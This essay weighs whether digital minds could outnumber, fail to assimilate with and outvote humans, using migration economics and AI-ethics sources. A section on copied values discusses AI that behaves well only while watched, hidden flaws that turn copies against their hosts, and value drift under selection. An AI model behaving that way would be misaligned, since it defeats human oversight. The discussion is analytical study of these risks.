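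Running billions of digital minds the size of a human brain seems to require too much electricity with current chips. Eight billion of them, at four or five chips each, would need more than 30,000 gigawatts at current power use per chip, hundreds of times the capacity of all AI data centres in 2025. Even if chip efficiency tripled every four years, reducing this thirtyfold would take more than a decade.

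If capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, successors to the chips in Epoch AI's study could run 8.3 billion streams within about two to five years of the end of 2025. The brain-based figure would pass 8.3 billion a little over a year after the later end of that range, but only if there were enough electricity. The estimates therefore differ more about whether there would be enough power than about when there would be enough chips for digital minds to outnumber people.

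Copying is already routine. A single rack of 72 GB300 chips can run about 4,000 agents from the same stored model, and operators start and stop them all day. This does not establish that any of the agents is a mind. Even if the model did have experiences, it is not obvious how many minds there would be, since the 4,000 agents share one set of stored weights and differ mainly in the text they are processing.

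The number of minds that a given amount of hardware can run also depends on their speed. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and that doubling a mind's speed would at first require about twice the hardware. At that rate, a machine that runs a hundred minds at ten times human speed could instead run a thousand at human speed. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly so that they need little hardware. A society that kept its promises to such copies could have far more members than its hardware could run at working speed.

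### Why falling wages do not deter copies

Human migrants can respond to high rents and low wages by staying at home, but a copy has no life at home to compare with the new one. Its maker decides whether to create it, based on whether it will earn more than it costs to run. If c is that running cost and w(N) is the wage when there are N workers, makers keep copying while w(N) is greater than c and stop when the two are equal. Copying could therefore drive wages below what humans need to live on, as Shulman and Bostrom fear, once natural resources become the limiting factor. Human immigrants could not keep wages that low for long, because they also have to eat. If copies did, people who live by their wages could starve while the economy produced more than ever, though those who owned land or chips might become very rich. Older digital minds could be in the same position as the human workers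 if newer ones did more with the same hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap to sustain. They think the hardware will become much cheaper than keeping a human brain and body alive. Comforts would also be cheap, since a virtual house costs far less than a real one, and digital minds would not need protection from bad weather, pollution, disease or old age. Aid would therefore bring only temporary relief. A transfer payment that covers the cost of another copy makes room for another claimant, so the demand for such payments is practically insatiable.

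Current costs only partly support this. Denain and colleagues compare GPT-5, which could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, with a software engineer, who would charge $50 to $100 for the hour it takes. But if a digital mind needs as much computing as a brain, it is not yet cheap. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at launch, so four or five of them that last four years cost roughly $40,000 a year, excluding electricity, which is much more than many people live on.

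This cost is falling, though how fast depends on the kind of mind. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate $40,000 would fall to $1,250 in about twelve and a half years. Software has improved much faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, partly because small new models can match large old ones. An employer who only wants the work done can switch to the smaller model. A detailed emulation of somebody's brain might not get cheaper this way, because a smaller program that gave the same answers might no longer be that person.

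Wages might also have to fall a long way before copying stopped. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, and every doubling of the workforce cuts wages by a fifth. Copying would then remain profitable for more than seventeen doublings, by which time the workforce would be over 130,000 times its original size. These numbers are invented, but makers would probably run out of chips before wages fell far enough to stop copying.

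### What could slow the growth

The running cost c could rise as copies multiply, because copies compete for chips and electricity much as migrants compete for flats. Hardware prices could therefore help limit copying, as rents help limit human migration. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, far faster than capacity, and expects the price of using the largest models to rise. Anthropic has already reduced how much its customers may use at peak hours.

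This is a good reason to doubt the monthly doublings, but it would protect the host population less than high rents do. A rise in rents falls on natives too, and the same is true here: in 2025 the demand for AI chips also raised the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles. And high prices attract new supply, which arrives faster for chips than for housing. No city has ever tripled its housing in a year. Karnofsky adds that digital people could probably do everything needed to make more computers, in which case the newcomers would be building their own accommodation. (Human immigrants do this as well, but they don't reproduce at the speed of construction.)

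Growth in hardware has already slowed once. On its home page, Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If investors lost confidence or the next power stations were late, the doubling time could lengthen from months to years, though the human population would still take far longer to double.

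Demand is harder to judge. The tenfold growth is in demand for the output of present AI systems, and customers who want code or translations do not particularly want the program to have feelings. If a mindless system does the same work on the same chips, a company has no commercial reason to make a mind. Digital minds might then remain curiosities in a few laboratories, as cloned sheep did after Dolly. Or they might be useful only when attached to robots, in which case their number could grow no faster than the number of robots. But this argument assumes that makers can tell which systems are minds and choose accordingly. If making systems more capable also makes them minds, customers who want better code will unknowingly increase the demand for digital minds.

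Some copies might not need to support themselves. Digital minds could want descendants and spend their savings on them, and a rich person who believed that happy lives make the world better could pay for millions of copies. The funders' money, rather than the copies' wages, would limit this kind of copying.

### What experts predicted in 2025

Many of these considerations come from *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025). In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

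The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Caviola and Saad then asked how fast digital minds would multiply. Respondents had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system, created by 2040. Their median estimates were that the total welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning their capacity to be benefited or harmed, would match that of a thousand humans in one year, a million in two years, a billion in five and a trillion in ten. A few minds with enormous welfare capacity could reach the same totals. But most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, so they were probably imagining a very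 large number of minds.

Each of those steps is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The medians therefore imply a doubling time of about five weeks in the second year, lengthening to six months in the second half of the decade. (They are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single respondent expected exactly this path.) The chip industry has never grown nearly as fast as doubling every five weeks. That rate makes sense only if the first copies fill machines that already exist, as some respondents expected. They described a "compute overhang", in which there will be enough hardware to run many digital minds by the time anyone can make one, because training a model takes much more computing than running it. Caviola and Saad compare this to the release of a new ChatGPT model, which is available to hundreds of millions of people as soon as OpenAI deploys it.

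We have good reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. In answering the question about speed, respondents also had to suppose that the first digital mind came by 2040, which the median respondent thought less likely than not. One respondent pointed out that if the first came that early, digital minds would probably be easy to make. A minority expected much slower growth. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, compared with the median of five. One respondent described a world in which people carelessly make a million digital minds in five years, realise what they have done and stop, so that the billionth comes centuries later.

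The survey is evidence that informed people consider very fast growth plausible, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the growth would be. The respondents' reasons suggest that a political decision could matter more than any technical limit.

### Are the two replies still good?

Advocates of open borders reply to the fear of swamping that migration is limited because the pool of people is finite and most would rather stay at home. That reply fails for digital minds, because copying doesn't depend on an existing population or on most minds being willing. An advocate could argue instead that hardware limits their number, which is a reasonable argument today. If digital minds need as much computing as brains, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run fewer than four million, and there is no prospect of enough electricity for eight billion any time soon. But if they need no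 more computing than present AI agents, the limit could rise above the human population within a few years. Nobody knows which is true, so hardware limits don't guarantee that humans would remain a majority, and they offer less reassurance every year.

The reply that newcomers arrive gradually holds up somewhat better, because factories and power stations take time to build. But most of what slows human migration would not slow copying. A migrant might mind being the first of their kind to arrive, but a copy would not, because it would remember the language, job and colleagues that its original knew. It would also have no fare to pay and no house to sell. Of the obstacles that Naik's contributors ranked highest, only jobs and housing have close counterparts for copies. Firms would need time to find uses for them, and builders would need time to supply the machines.

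Growth could also begin abruptly, if millions of copies moved into hardware that companies had built for something else. A shortage of hardware limits how many minds exist at once, but not how quickly they are replaced. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, and that economic pressure might make this common. A full data centre could therefore replace its entire population overnight with no new hardware, whereas a country that admits no more people than leave it changes slowly, because each newcomer takes years to settle in and usually stays for decades.

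So digital minds would probably still arrive gradually in the middle of the process, after copies have filled the existing machines and while builders are adding new ones. This stage would last years rather than decades. Caplan expects businesses to prepare for their new workers and customers. On the survey's median forecast, they would have about five years to do so before digital minds mattered as much, in total, as a billion people.

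## Would digital minds assimilate, or arrive already assimilated?

Even a sudden influx might do little harm to a country's culture or politics if the newcomers soon came to think and behave like their hosts. Advocates of open borders expect this of human migrants, and a good deal of evidence supports them. But people assimilate over decades or generations, and a population of copies could multiply many times before the first copies had assimilated.

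### How people assimilate

Open Borders' *Assimilation problems* distinguishes three kinds of assimilation. Immigrants assimilate linguistically when they learn the local language, emotionally when they come to feel loyal to the new country, and politically when they come to share its political values. They can assimilate in one of these ways without the others. Someone who speaks perfect English may still think that newspapers should need a licence from the government.

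Researchers mostly measure things that are easier to observe. The Migration Policy Institute uses five indicators: how well immigrants speak the language, how they do at school and work, whether they take part in politics, where they live and whom they mix with. By these measures, recent immigrants to the United States are integrating well, though the process usually takes more than one generation. Their children reliably get more education, better jobs and more wealth than their parents, and marriages between ethnic groups become more common. Pew Research Center's *Hispanic Identity Fades Across Generations as Immigrant Connections Fall Away* reports that English becomes dominant among later generations while Spanish declines.

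The economists Ran Abramitzky and Leah Boustan compared today's immigrants with those of the late nineteenth century, using old census records and modern tax records to follow millions of immigrants and their children. According to ScienceBlog's *A Century of Continuity*, they found that the pattern of assimilation has changed surprisingly little, although immigrants now come from different countries. Caplan thinks no one needs statistics to see that immigrants assimilate. In Bet On It's *Immigrant Assimilation Is Obviously High*, he writes that immigrants' children are dramatically different from their parents, and that the best quick test of whether people have assimilated is to listen to how they talk.

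On average, immigrants' political opinions differ from natives' less than critics fear. Caplan and Naik compare the two groups using the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The foreign-born are 8 percentage points more likely to prefer spending on social programs to tax cuts. They are also 0.19 standard deviations less supportive of free speech for unpopular minorities, a small enough gap that the two groups' answers mostly overlap. Foreign-born high school dropouts are considerably less supportive of it, at 0.59 standard deviations below natives.

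### Israel's institutions after the Soviet influx

Critics worry most that such opinions could damage a country's institutions. In *Does mass immigration destroy institutions?*, Powell, Clark and Nowrasteh (2017) looked for this damage in Israel, where Soviet immigrants enlarged the population by 20% during the 1990s.

Israel was a good place to test whether immigrants import the politics of the country they left. The newcomers came from a country that had been socialist for seventy years, and Israel gave them citizenship on the day they landed, with the right to vote and to run for office. They used both rights quickly, and by 1996 an immigrant party was in the governing coalition. If they had brought their old country's politics with them, Israel should have become more socialist.

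Israel's economy became freer after the influx, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Nowrasteh works. The figures come from an index of economic freedom that runs from 0 to 10 and rewards low taxes and spending, secure property, stable money, open trade and light regulation. Before the influx, Israel scored 4.92, below the world average of 5.77, and ranked 92nd. Its score rose by 45% over the decade, and by 2000 it ranked 54th. Israeli parties seem to have understood that their new voters disliked socialism, because they courted them with anti-socialist propaganda.

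According to the Cato summary itself, the timing does not prove that immigration caused the reforms. The index measures how closely a country follows free-market policies, so a social democrat might not call all of the change an improvement.

People who have just left a socialist country may also dislike socialism more than their hosts do, which would explain the reforms even if no one had adopted Israeli habits. Either way, the immigrants did not bring Soviet politics with them, contrary to what critics would have predicted.

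*How Mass Immigration Affects Countries with Weak Economic Institutions* estimates that Jordan's economic institutions improved significantly and lastingly after refugees equal to 10% of its population arrived in 1990 and 1991. But in a debate on Cato Unbound, Peter Skerry doubted that Americans can learn much from such cases, because Israel and Jordan each absorbed one large wave, while immigration to the United States has continued since 1965.

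### Do migrants' values persist?

The economist Garett Jones, in *The Culture Transplant*, argues that migrants make the economies they join resemble the ones they left. He writes that people who moved between countries over the last five centuries "almost never fully assimilated". In an interview with Daniel Kennelly, in *Migration and Culture*, he said that the descendants of immigrants from Italy and Sweden still resemble the people of those countries in how much they save, what they think of regulation and whether they trust strangers.

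Jones supports some mass immigration. He suggests that Egypt, Paraguay and Indonesia each admit Chinese immigrants equal to about 2% of their population every year for a dozen years, because he expects these immigrants to bring the habits that made Singapore and Taiwan rich. He worries about large flows from the poorest countries to the most innovative ones. In *Rejecting the Culture Transplant*, Arnold Kling quotes Jones's prediction that these flows would eventually bring worse government, more corruption and more social conflict.

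A reply on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog points out that one measure of culture in the research behind the book awkwardly implies that immigrants from a long list of populous countries, including India and Pakistan, would make Americans substantially richer. The writer doubts both the measures and the idea that immigrants change their hosts' culture as much as Jones believes.

Jones and his critics may disagree less about the facts than they appear to, because immigrants' children can earn as much as natives while trusting strangers no more than their grandparents did. Clemens and Pritchett (2016) discuss this mismatch in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions*, citing research on five groups of immigrants to the United States in which most of the earnings gap with natives closed within ten years. Other studies, however, find that attitudes such as trust take generations to change.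 Trust may matter little for productivity, or distrustful people may harm their neighbours' productivity but not their own, or the harm may appear only when there are a great many of them.

### Transmission, assimilation and congestion

Clemens and Pritchett built a model to find out how much immigration would make a rich country less productive. The answer depends on three quantities. Transmission is the share of the productivity gap between the migrants' home country and the rich country that migrants bring with them. Assimilation is the rate at which they lose it. Congestion is how much the harm per migrant grows as the number of unassimilated migrants increases.

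Suppose that each year migrants equal to a fraction m of the workforce arrive, and a fraction a of the unassimilated migrants assimilate. When m is small, the unassimilated share of the workforce, φ, levels off at about m/a. The rich country then loses a fraction γτφ/(1 − cφ) of its productivity, where γ is the original gap between the countries, τ is transmission and c is congestion.

Clemens and Pritchett estimated transmission and assimilation from American census data on immigrants from nine countries. Five years after arriving, immigrants from Bangladesh earn about 46% less than Americans of the same age, sex and education. Bangladesh's productivity is about 92% below America's, so roughly half of that productivity gap seems to have come with them. The earnings gap then closes at about 5% a year. Across the nine countries, this rate of assimilation ranges from 2.6% to 12.8%.

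For congestion, they compared parts of the United States with different shares of immigrants. Average earnings are only about 10% lower where 70% of residents are foreign-born than where hardly any are, so they treat 0.5 as a generous upper limit for c.

Rich countries now admit about 0.3% of their population a year from poorer ones. With assimilation at 5%, about 6% of the workforce would be unassimilated at any time. If γ is 0.8 and both τ and c are 0.5, productivity would be about 2.5% lower than without these workers, but the migrants themselves would gain enormously. Clemens and Pritchett find that the rate of migration that would maximise world output is at least several times the present rate for all nine countries. Their model does not support fully open borders, though, because the losses would outweigh the gains if migration were fast enough.

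The Cato summary notes an important weakness in the model, which is that it infers transmission and assimilation from immigrants' earnings. Those may be a poor guide to immigrants' effect on institutions. Assimilation may also be slower where immigrants are concentrated. City Journal reports that between 1880 and 1930 the children of immigrants married outside their group less often in New York and Massachusetts than in Wyoming or Montana. This is partly because an Italian in Wyoming had few other Italians to marry, but growing up among Italians presumably also slowed some New Yorkers' assimilation.

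### Why speed matters

A simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what happens when newcomers multiply quickly. Clemens and Pritchett did not apply their model to digital minds.

Let N be the number of newcomers, growing at a yearly rate g, and let U be the number who have not yet assimilated. Every newcomer starts out unassimilated, so U gains gN each year, and it loses aU as newcomers assimilate at a yearly rate a. If both rates stay constant, the unassimilated share of newcomers, U/N, tends towards g/(g + a), regardless of how many came at the beginning.

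At an assimilation rate of 5% a year, close to the Bangladeshi figure, half of any group assimilates in about fourteen years. If the number of newcomers grows by 2% a year, the unassimilated share settles at 2/7, or 29%. If it doubles every year, the share is 93%, and if it doubles every month, over 99%. Each individual still assimilates as fast as before, but when a population doubles every month, half of its members have been there for less than a month.

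Digital minds might learn much faster than people do. If their number doubled every month, half of each new group would have to assimilate within about twelve days to hold the unassimilated share at 29%. This is not absurd, because a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human could gain fourteen years of experience in five days, and could spend that time reading what its hosts had written.

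However, human immigrants learn a good deal from dealing with their hosts at work, at school and in their neighbourhoods, and the hosts of digital minds would still live at human speed. To a mind that thought a thousand times faster, a neighbour's ten-minute story would seem to last several days. Copies would also soon outnumber humans, and most would then have to learn the host society's habits from one another. If assimilation happens after newcomers arrive, with their hosts' help, it could not keep up with rapid copying.

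### Copying an assimilated mind

In a better version of the advocates' reply, newcomers assimilate before they arrive. Econlib (2012) quotes Nathan Smith's argument that globalisation "has half-Americanized half the world already". Smith thinks many foreigners today know more about democracy, English, American films and American companies than immigrants from the Habsburg or Russian empires did, and could fit into an American office almost at once. Caplan calls such people pre-assimilated.

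Naik offered himself as an example in the comments. He grew up in Delhi, went to college in Chennai and then moved to Chicago for his doctorate. The move to Chennai was the bigger shock, partly because he had more trouble with the language there.

Smith and Caplan were writing about people, but their idea seems to suit copies even better. Suppose a digital mind has lived in Ohio for twenty years, speaks like its neighbours and believes in jury trials. A copy made from its stored state has the same accent and beliefs from its first moment. A human immigrant who assimilates cannot pass these on so directly, because even his children have to learn them from scratch.

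If only a fraction p of new copies arrive unassimilated, the unassimilated share instead tends towards p × g/(g + a), which can never exceed p. With p at 1%, at most 1% of the copies would be unassimilated in the long run, even if the total doubled every month. Fast copying no longer leaves most minds unassimilated, because it multiplies the assimilated minds as fast as the rest.

An emulation of a human citizen would be the clearest case of a mind that arrives already assimilated, since a copy of a lifelong Dane would be as Danish as the original. Minds trained on human writing would also start with a large share of human culture. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one participant objected to comparing AI with a foreign people because AIs do not live on another continent and will exist only once humans have made and taught them.

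But knowing a culture is different from sharing it. One of Econlib's readers complained that enjoying a Batman film does not make someone American, any more than speaking Chinese, watching kung-fu films and eating tofu makes an American Chinese. This is a fair criticism of Smith, and it applies even more to digital minds. Caplan's test of listening to how people talk works because humans usually pick up an accent and attitudes together, by growing up somewhere. A mind trained on a vast library could speak perfect English without adopting any of the opinions it had read, many of which contradict each other.

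### Can hosts rely on copied values?

The films that partly Americanised the world were mostly made to sell tickets. But a developer partly chooses a digital mind's values, and could change those values and then make a million copies of the mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it may become possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause. A company in California might give its copies values that suit California, or the company itself, and then run them in Denmark.

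An optimist could rightly answer that parents, churches and schools already shape the values of future citizens, and that developers want products their customers can live with. But no school can produce a million adults with the same opinions in a week. The host society would probably need some say over which minds people copied. Human migrants who pick up its culture from films before they arrive need no such supervision.

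Developers might also fail to give a mind the values they intended. Training works largely by rewarding behavior, and minds with different values may behave the same way while someone is watching. A citizenship test has a similar weakness, because an applicant who despises the constitution can still learn the answers. Bostrom and Shulman think that even if an AI were trustworthy, humans would find this hard to verify, especially if it were capable of sophisticated strategic thinking.

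Copying gives the hosts one advantage. They could watch a single mind for ten years before letting anyone else duplicate it, and run copies through thousands of staged situations to see how it behaved. No immigration officer can do that with a person. But a lone mind on probation has little power, and its good behaviour may not show what it would do as one of a billion. Companies would also be reluctant to wait ten years while their competitors sold newer models.

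The copies' values could change as their experiences diverged. Another participant in the Overcoming Bias discussion feared that competition would make this worse. If the copies that cared least about humans gained more resources and made more copies of themselves, the kindness humans had taught the first generation might not survive ten generations of selection.

The hosts could counter this drift by always copying from the original stored state. Rapid copying would then help, because new copies would keep reducing the share that had drifted. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind review later changes to it and veto them. The drawback of both methods is that a mind stored in 2040 keeps the culture of 2040, while its hosts' culture will have changed.

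Keeping copies alike creates a different danger, because they may all share the same flaw. Suppose that one mind in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes it turn against its hosts in a crisis. Among a million minds with separate origins, about 10,000 would have the flaw, and the other 990,000 could help to stop them. If all million are copies of one mind, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that every one does. The expected number of flawed minds is the same, but only the second society faces a serious risk that every mind will turn against its hosts at once. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could also exploit the similarity between copies, by experimenting on one until a manipulation worked and then using that manipulation on the rest.

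If the million came from a hundred lineages, total failure would be very unlikely, though there would be about a 63% chance that at least one lineage was flawed. Human migrants already have this kind of diversity, which is one of the few ways in which a large group of strangers is safer than many copies of someone we trust.

### When the newcomers are the majority

Even newcomers who want to fit in may change the culture they join. In response to this concern, Caplan argues on Econlib (2020) that immigrants would adopt natives' ways even if they outnumbered the natives, because immigrants usually arrive with low status and can raise it by imitation. Natives may borrow immigrants' recipes, but they gain little by imitating immigrants in anything important.

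A reader, John Hall, replied that immigrants may instead assimilate to the average culture of the place where they live. If so, a large enough influx would change the average, and later arrivals would assimilate to a blend. He admitted this was an empirical question. Another reader noted that Argentina and Uruguay received many Italians and still resemble their neighbours more than they resemble Italy, which is some evidence for Caplan.

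Clemens and Pritchett use a hypothetical country to show how a rule can last after the people who made it are gone. The country has 100 people, who all drive on the right. Every year five of them leave and five people arrive from a country where everyone drives on the left. After twenty years nobody from the original population remains, but everyone probably still drives on the right, because any newcomer who drove on the left would have crashed.

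The example works because only five people arrive at a time. If two hundred left-side drivers arrived on the same morning, the original hundred would be safest changing sides. Copies that already drove on the right would avoid this problem, which is why pre-assimilation is much more promising than assimilation after arrival. An enormous majority of minds that shared the host culture might even preserve it.

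Caplan's argument about status is less helpful, because digital minds might not arrive with low status. If they were faster, more knowledgeable and better at most jobs, humans could have more to gain by imitating them. By his reasoning, the culture would then shift toward the newcomers'.

History is not entirely reassuring either. Clemens and Pritchett cite Australia, whose population grew from 334,000 in 1820 to 24 million in 2015, mostly through immigration, and which is now among the most productive countries in the world. But when British settlement began, the host population was Aboriginal, and the settlers took most of its land and replaced its institutions. So a country can become highly productive even when immigration is a disaster for the people who were there first.

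Copies and humans could also share values but have different interests. A copy of a lifelong Dane might cherish Danish democracy and still prefer power stations to hospitals, since it would need electricity and would never fall ill. If it thought a thousand times faster than its neighbours, the four years between elections would feel like four thousand years to it. It might reasonably want different laws while remaining just as Danish.

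### Designing minds to be loyal

Shared culture may not be enough to keep humans safe, so humans might try to design what digital minds want. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to uphold certain rights and privileges for humans, and that would design their successors to want the same. Humans would then be safe even when vastly outnumbered.

Shulman and Bostrom defend the privileges as a compromise. If digital minds made the world astronomically rich, humans could live splendidly on 0.01% of its resources and leave the rest to minds that might get more good out of them. Someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing, and humans would lose little compared with keeping everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the common view that a society may protect minorities with expensive needs. Their examples include the elderly,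 the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Even if the privileges are fair, it may be wrong to secure them by designing minds that will consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would feel about doing the same to human children. Parents and schools teach respect for existing institutions, but most people would be more troubled by engineering eggs and sperm so that children grew up with a particular loyalty. A child can argue with a teacher, but she can't argue with engineering done before she has a mind.

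They see two differences with digital minds. First, programmers may have no default to leave alone. They must train a mind on some objective and give it some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child's deeper inclinations might conflict with her loyalty and leave her guilty or thwarted. But designers might be able to make a digital mind more unified, or add the loyalty with a "light touch" that did not hinder its other projects.

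The argument about defaults is weaker for some minds than for others. An emulation of a human brain has an obvious default, the values of the person whose brain was emulated, so adding loyalty would look much more like tampering. Also, a designer must choose something, but that does not make every choice acceptable, just as parents have to bring up their children somehow but may not bring them up to be servants.

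It is hard to say how far loyalty differs from servitude. A participant in the Overcoming Bias discussion imagined a human who, by an accident of nature, wanted only to clean houses for almost no pay. The participant thought that letting him do so would not be slavery and that stopping him might be cruel, but was less sure that anyone should deliberately create such a person, however happy he turned out to be.

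Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs particular motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. They also think engineered consent is an unreliable safeguard. One unusually compliant mind could agree to terrible conditions and then copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would want such workers. They also oppose making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made.

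A mind that respected human property and otherwise lived as it pleased would be far from such an underclass. Still, its loyalty would differ from the assimilation Caplan describes, in which immigrants learn English and adopt local customs because they expect to benefit, and can stop if they change their minds. Designers could leave digital minds the same freedom to reconsider, but then humans could not be sure of keeping their privileges. If designers made the loyalty permanent, humans would be safer, but the digital minds would be less free than any immigrant the advocates of open borders had in mind.

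## Could copies outvote humans, and could voting rules prevent it?

If designers leave digital minds free to reconsider their loyalty to humans, humans will have to rely on the law for protection, and in a democracy a majority can change the law. Advocates of open borders have long faced a milder version of this fear of being outvoted, directed at immigrants. They answer it with evidence about how immigrants vote and how often they abstain.

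### Why migrants' votes change so little

Caplan and Naik report that immigrants and natives differ only a little over social spending and free speech, and that most other gaps are moderate. Foreign-born Americans are 0.11 standard deviations more liberal than natives overall, and 0.35 more favourable to regulation and redistribution. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average immigrant is at about the 64th percentile of natives in support for regulation and redistribution, and the average foreign-born high school dropout, at 0.81 standard deviations, is at about the 79th.

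But many of them never vote. Legal residents must wait five years before they can even apply for citizenship, and Caplan and Naik expect fewer to bother under open borders, because people could live and work in the country without it. In the 2008 presidential election, only 25% of eligible foreign-born dropouts voted. Natives also react to newcomers, often by becoming less willing to pay for a welfare state that strangers will use, and this pushes policy away from what the immigrants themselves prefer. Most studies that measure the effect of immigration on the size of government find little. (The figures are American and date from 2014 or earlier, so they can't settle what a far larger flow would do.)

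To see how much protection this gives, suppose 150 million people vote and Party A beats Party B by 51% to 49%, or 76.5 million votes to 73.5 million. Now add immigrants, 57% of whom vote for Party B. That is eight points more than among natives, the same gap as on social spending. For Party B to draw level, about 21 million immigrants would have to vote. If only a quarter of eligible immigrants voted, that would take about 86 million new citizens.

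Immigrants do differ a good deal from natives on one subject. They are 0.76 standard deviations more opposed to government regulation of immigration. Caplan and Naik presumably welcome this, but if digital minds similarly opposed regulation of copying, each new group of voters would make it easier to create the next.

### Voters made to order

The immigrants in these surveys came for work or family and weren't chosen for their opinions. Their votes partly cancel out. If a party could order copies of one of its own supporters, the copies' votes would not cancel out. In the imaginary election, slightly more than 3 million identical voters would reverse the result, about a seventh of the number of immigrants needed. Control could pass to the copies when they made up only 2% of the electorate.

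Copies would not stay a minority for long. Starting from one mind, it takes 22 doublings to exceed 3 million copies, enough to decide an election, and 28 to exceed 150 million, enough to be the majority of voters. Copies would go from the first point to the second in about six years if they doubled every year, or about six months if they doubled every month.

Real elections can be decided by fewer votes. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 43,000 votes, and without those states he would not have had an Electoral College majority. Immigrants tend to settle near relatives and work, but a maker of copies could run them in whichever state had the closest race, if the law treated a mind as living where its hardware was.

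Turnout would also depend on the maker. Caviola and Saad point out that some digital minds may have no interest in politics, and that companies may train them not to claim rights, to avoid regulation and public controversy. Digital minds might then vote even less than immigrants do. But a maker who wanted votes could just as easily produce minds that always voted. The five-year wait for citizenship would help a little more, since it would stop anyone from creating voters shortly before an election.

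The cost of hardware might deter some makers. At roughly $40,000 a year for the hardware a brain-sized mind would need, three million copies would cost $120 billion a year, far more than the roughly $16 billion that all sides spent on the 2024 American federal elections. If the cost fell to $1,000 per copy, the total would be $3 billion a year. The copies could also work between elections and earn back what they cost to run.

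### Who counts as one voter?

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce reliable voters, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If anyone may create voters and every vote counts equally, whoever can afford to create the most voters wins. But limiting creation raises questions about reproductive freedom.

Voting rules could deny digital minds the vote altogether, but that might wrong them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of human brains. She thinks much as an ordinary adult does and lives under laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she can't vote or own property. The company also prevents her from forming political views, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad think this treatment plausibly wrongs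 her, because rational beings like her have a strong interest in having a say in the arrangements they live under.

It would be easy to give Emma one vote if she were the only one of her kind. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, describes a being for which no number of votes seems right. On Monday it is a single mind, much like a human one. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which do various tasks. On Wednesday they merge into one mind that remembers all thousand Tuesdays. On Thursday it divides again, and this time 200 of the duplicates leave permanently to lead separate lives.

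If each copy of a being gets a vote, the being can divide just before an election and choose the winner. If a thousand copies share one vote and 200 of them want lives of their own, those 200 have almost no political voice. They could regain it by merging with the others, but Schwitzgebel thinks that might resemble a death sentence, since each would stop existing as a separate individual.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, trace the difficulty to the assumption behind equal voting that persons are discrete and easy to count. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, but election officials have never needed to settle the question because each citizen has one body for life. If an AI system can duplicate itself and merge with its duplicates or with other systems, there is no clear number of persons to count.

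Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think this excuses anyone. They follow John Rawls in holding that a person is any being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good that it can pursue and revise. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both, even without feelings, although they doubt that any present system does. Such a system would be a free and equal person with claims on the state. But its claims might differ greatly from a human's, so they reject simply extending existing human rights to it. They ask how many votes it should have but do not answer.

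A state could stipulate what counts as one voter. Laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the voting age, and few people object. But a teenager can't change her age to qualify. If the law counted running instances, a digital mind could run more of them on election day. If it counted stored states, someone could store slightly different ones. So the vagueness matters less than how easily digital minds, or their owners, could exploit any definition.

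The right definition also depends on the purpose of voting. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says that voting might be a way to find the truth by collecting diverse perspectives, or a way to count preferences because preferences ought to decide the outcome.

If the purpose of voting is to find the right answer, a thousand copies that reason identically deserve about as much weight as one voter. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group can be right much more often than any one member. Suppose 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right about some question and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the voters are 1,001 identical copies, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 55% of the time.

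If the purpose of voting is to count preferences, it makes no difference that the copies agree. A law that cut off their electricity would harm a thousand beings, each with as much at stake as a human facing starvation. Sebo notes that their agreement might still be worrying, as the tyranny of a majority always is. Most defences of democracy appeal to both purposes, which is probably why it seems not quite right to give the copies either one vote between them or a thousand.

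### A thousandth of a vote each

Under vote sharing, an original and its copies divide one vote among them. Shulman and Bostrom mention this rule as one way to keep elections from going to whoever can afford the most "voting-clones". If an original makes 999 copies, each of the thousand minds has a thousandth of a vote. Together they still have only one vote, so nobody would win an election by making copies.

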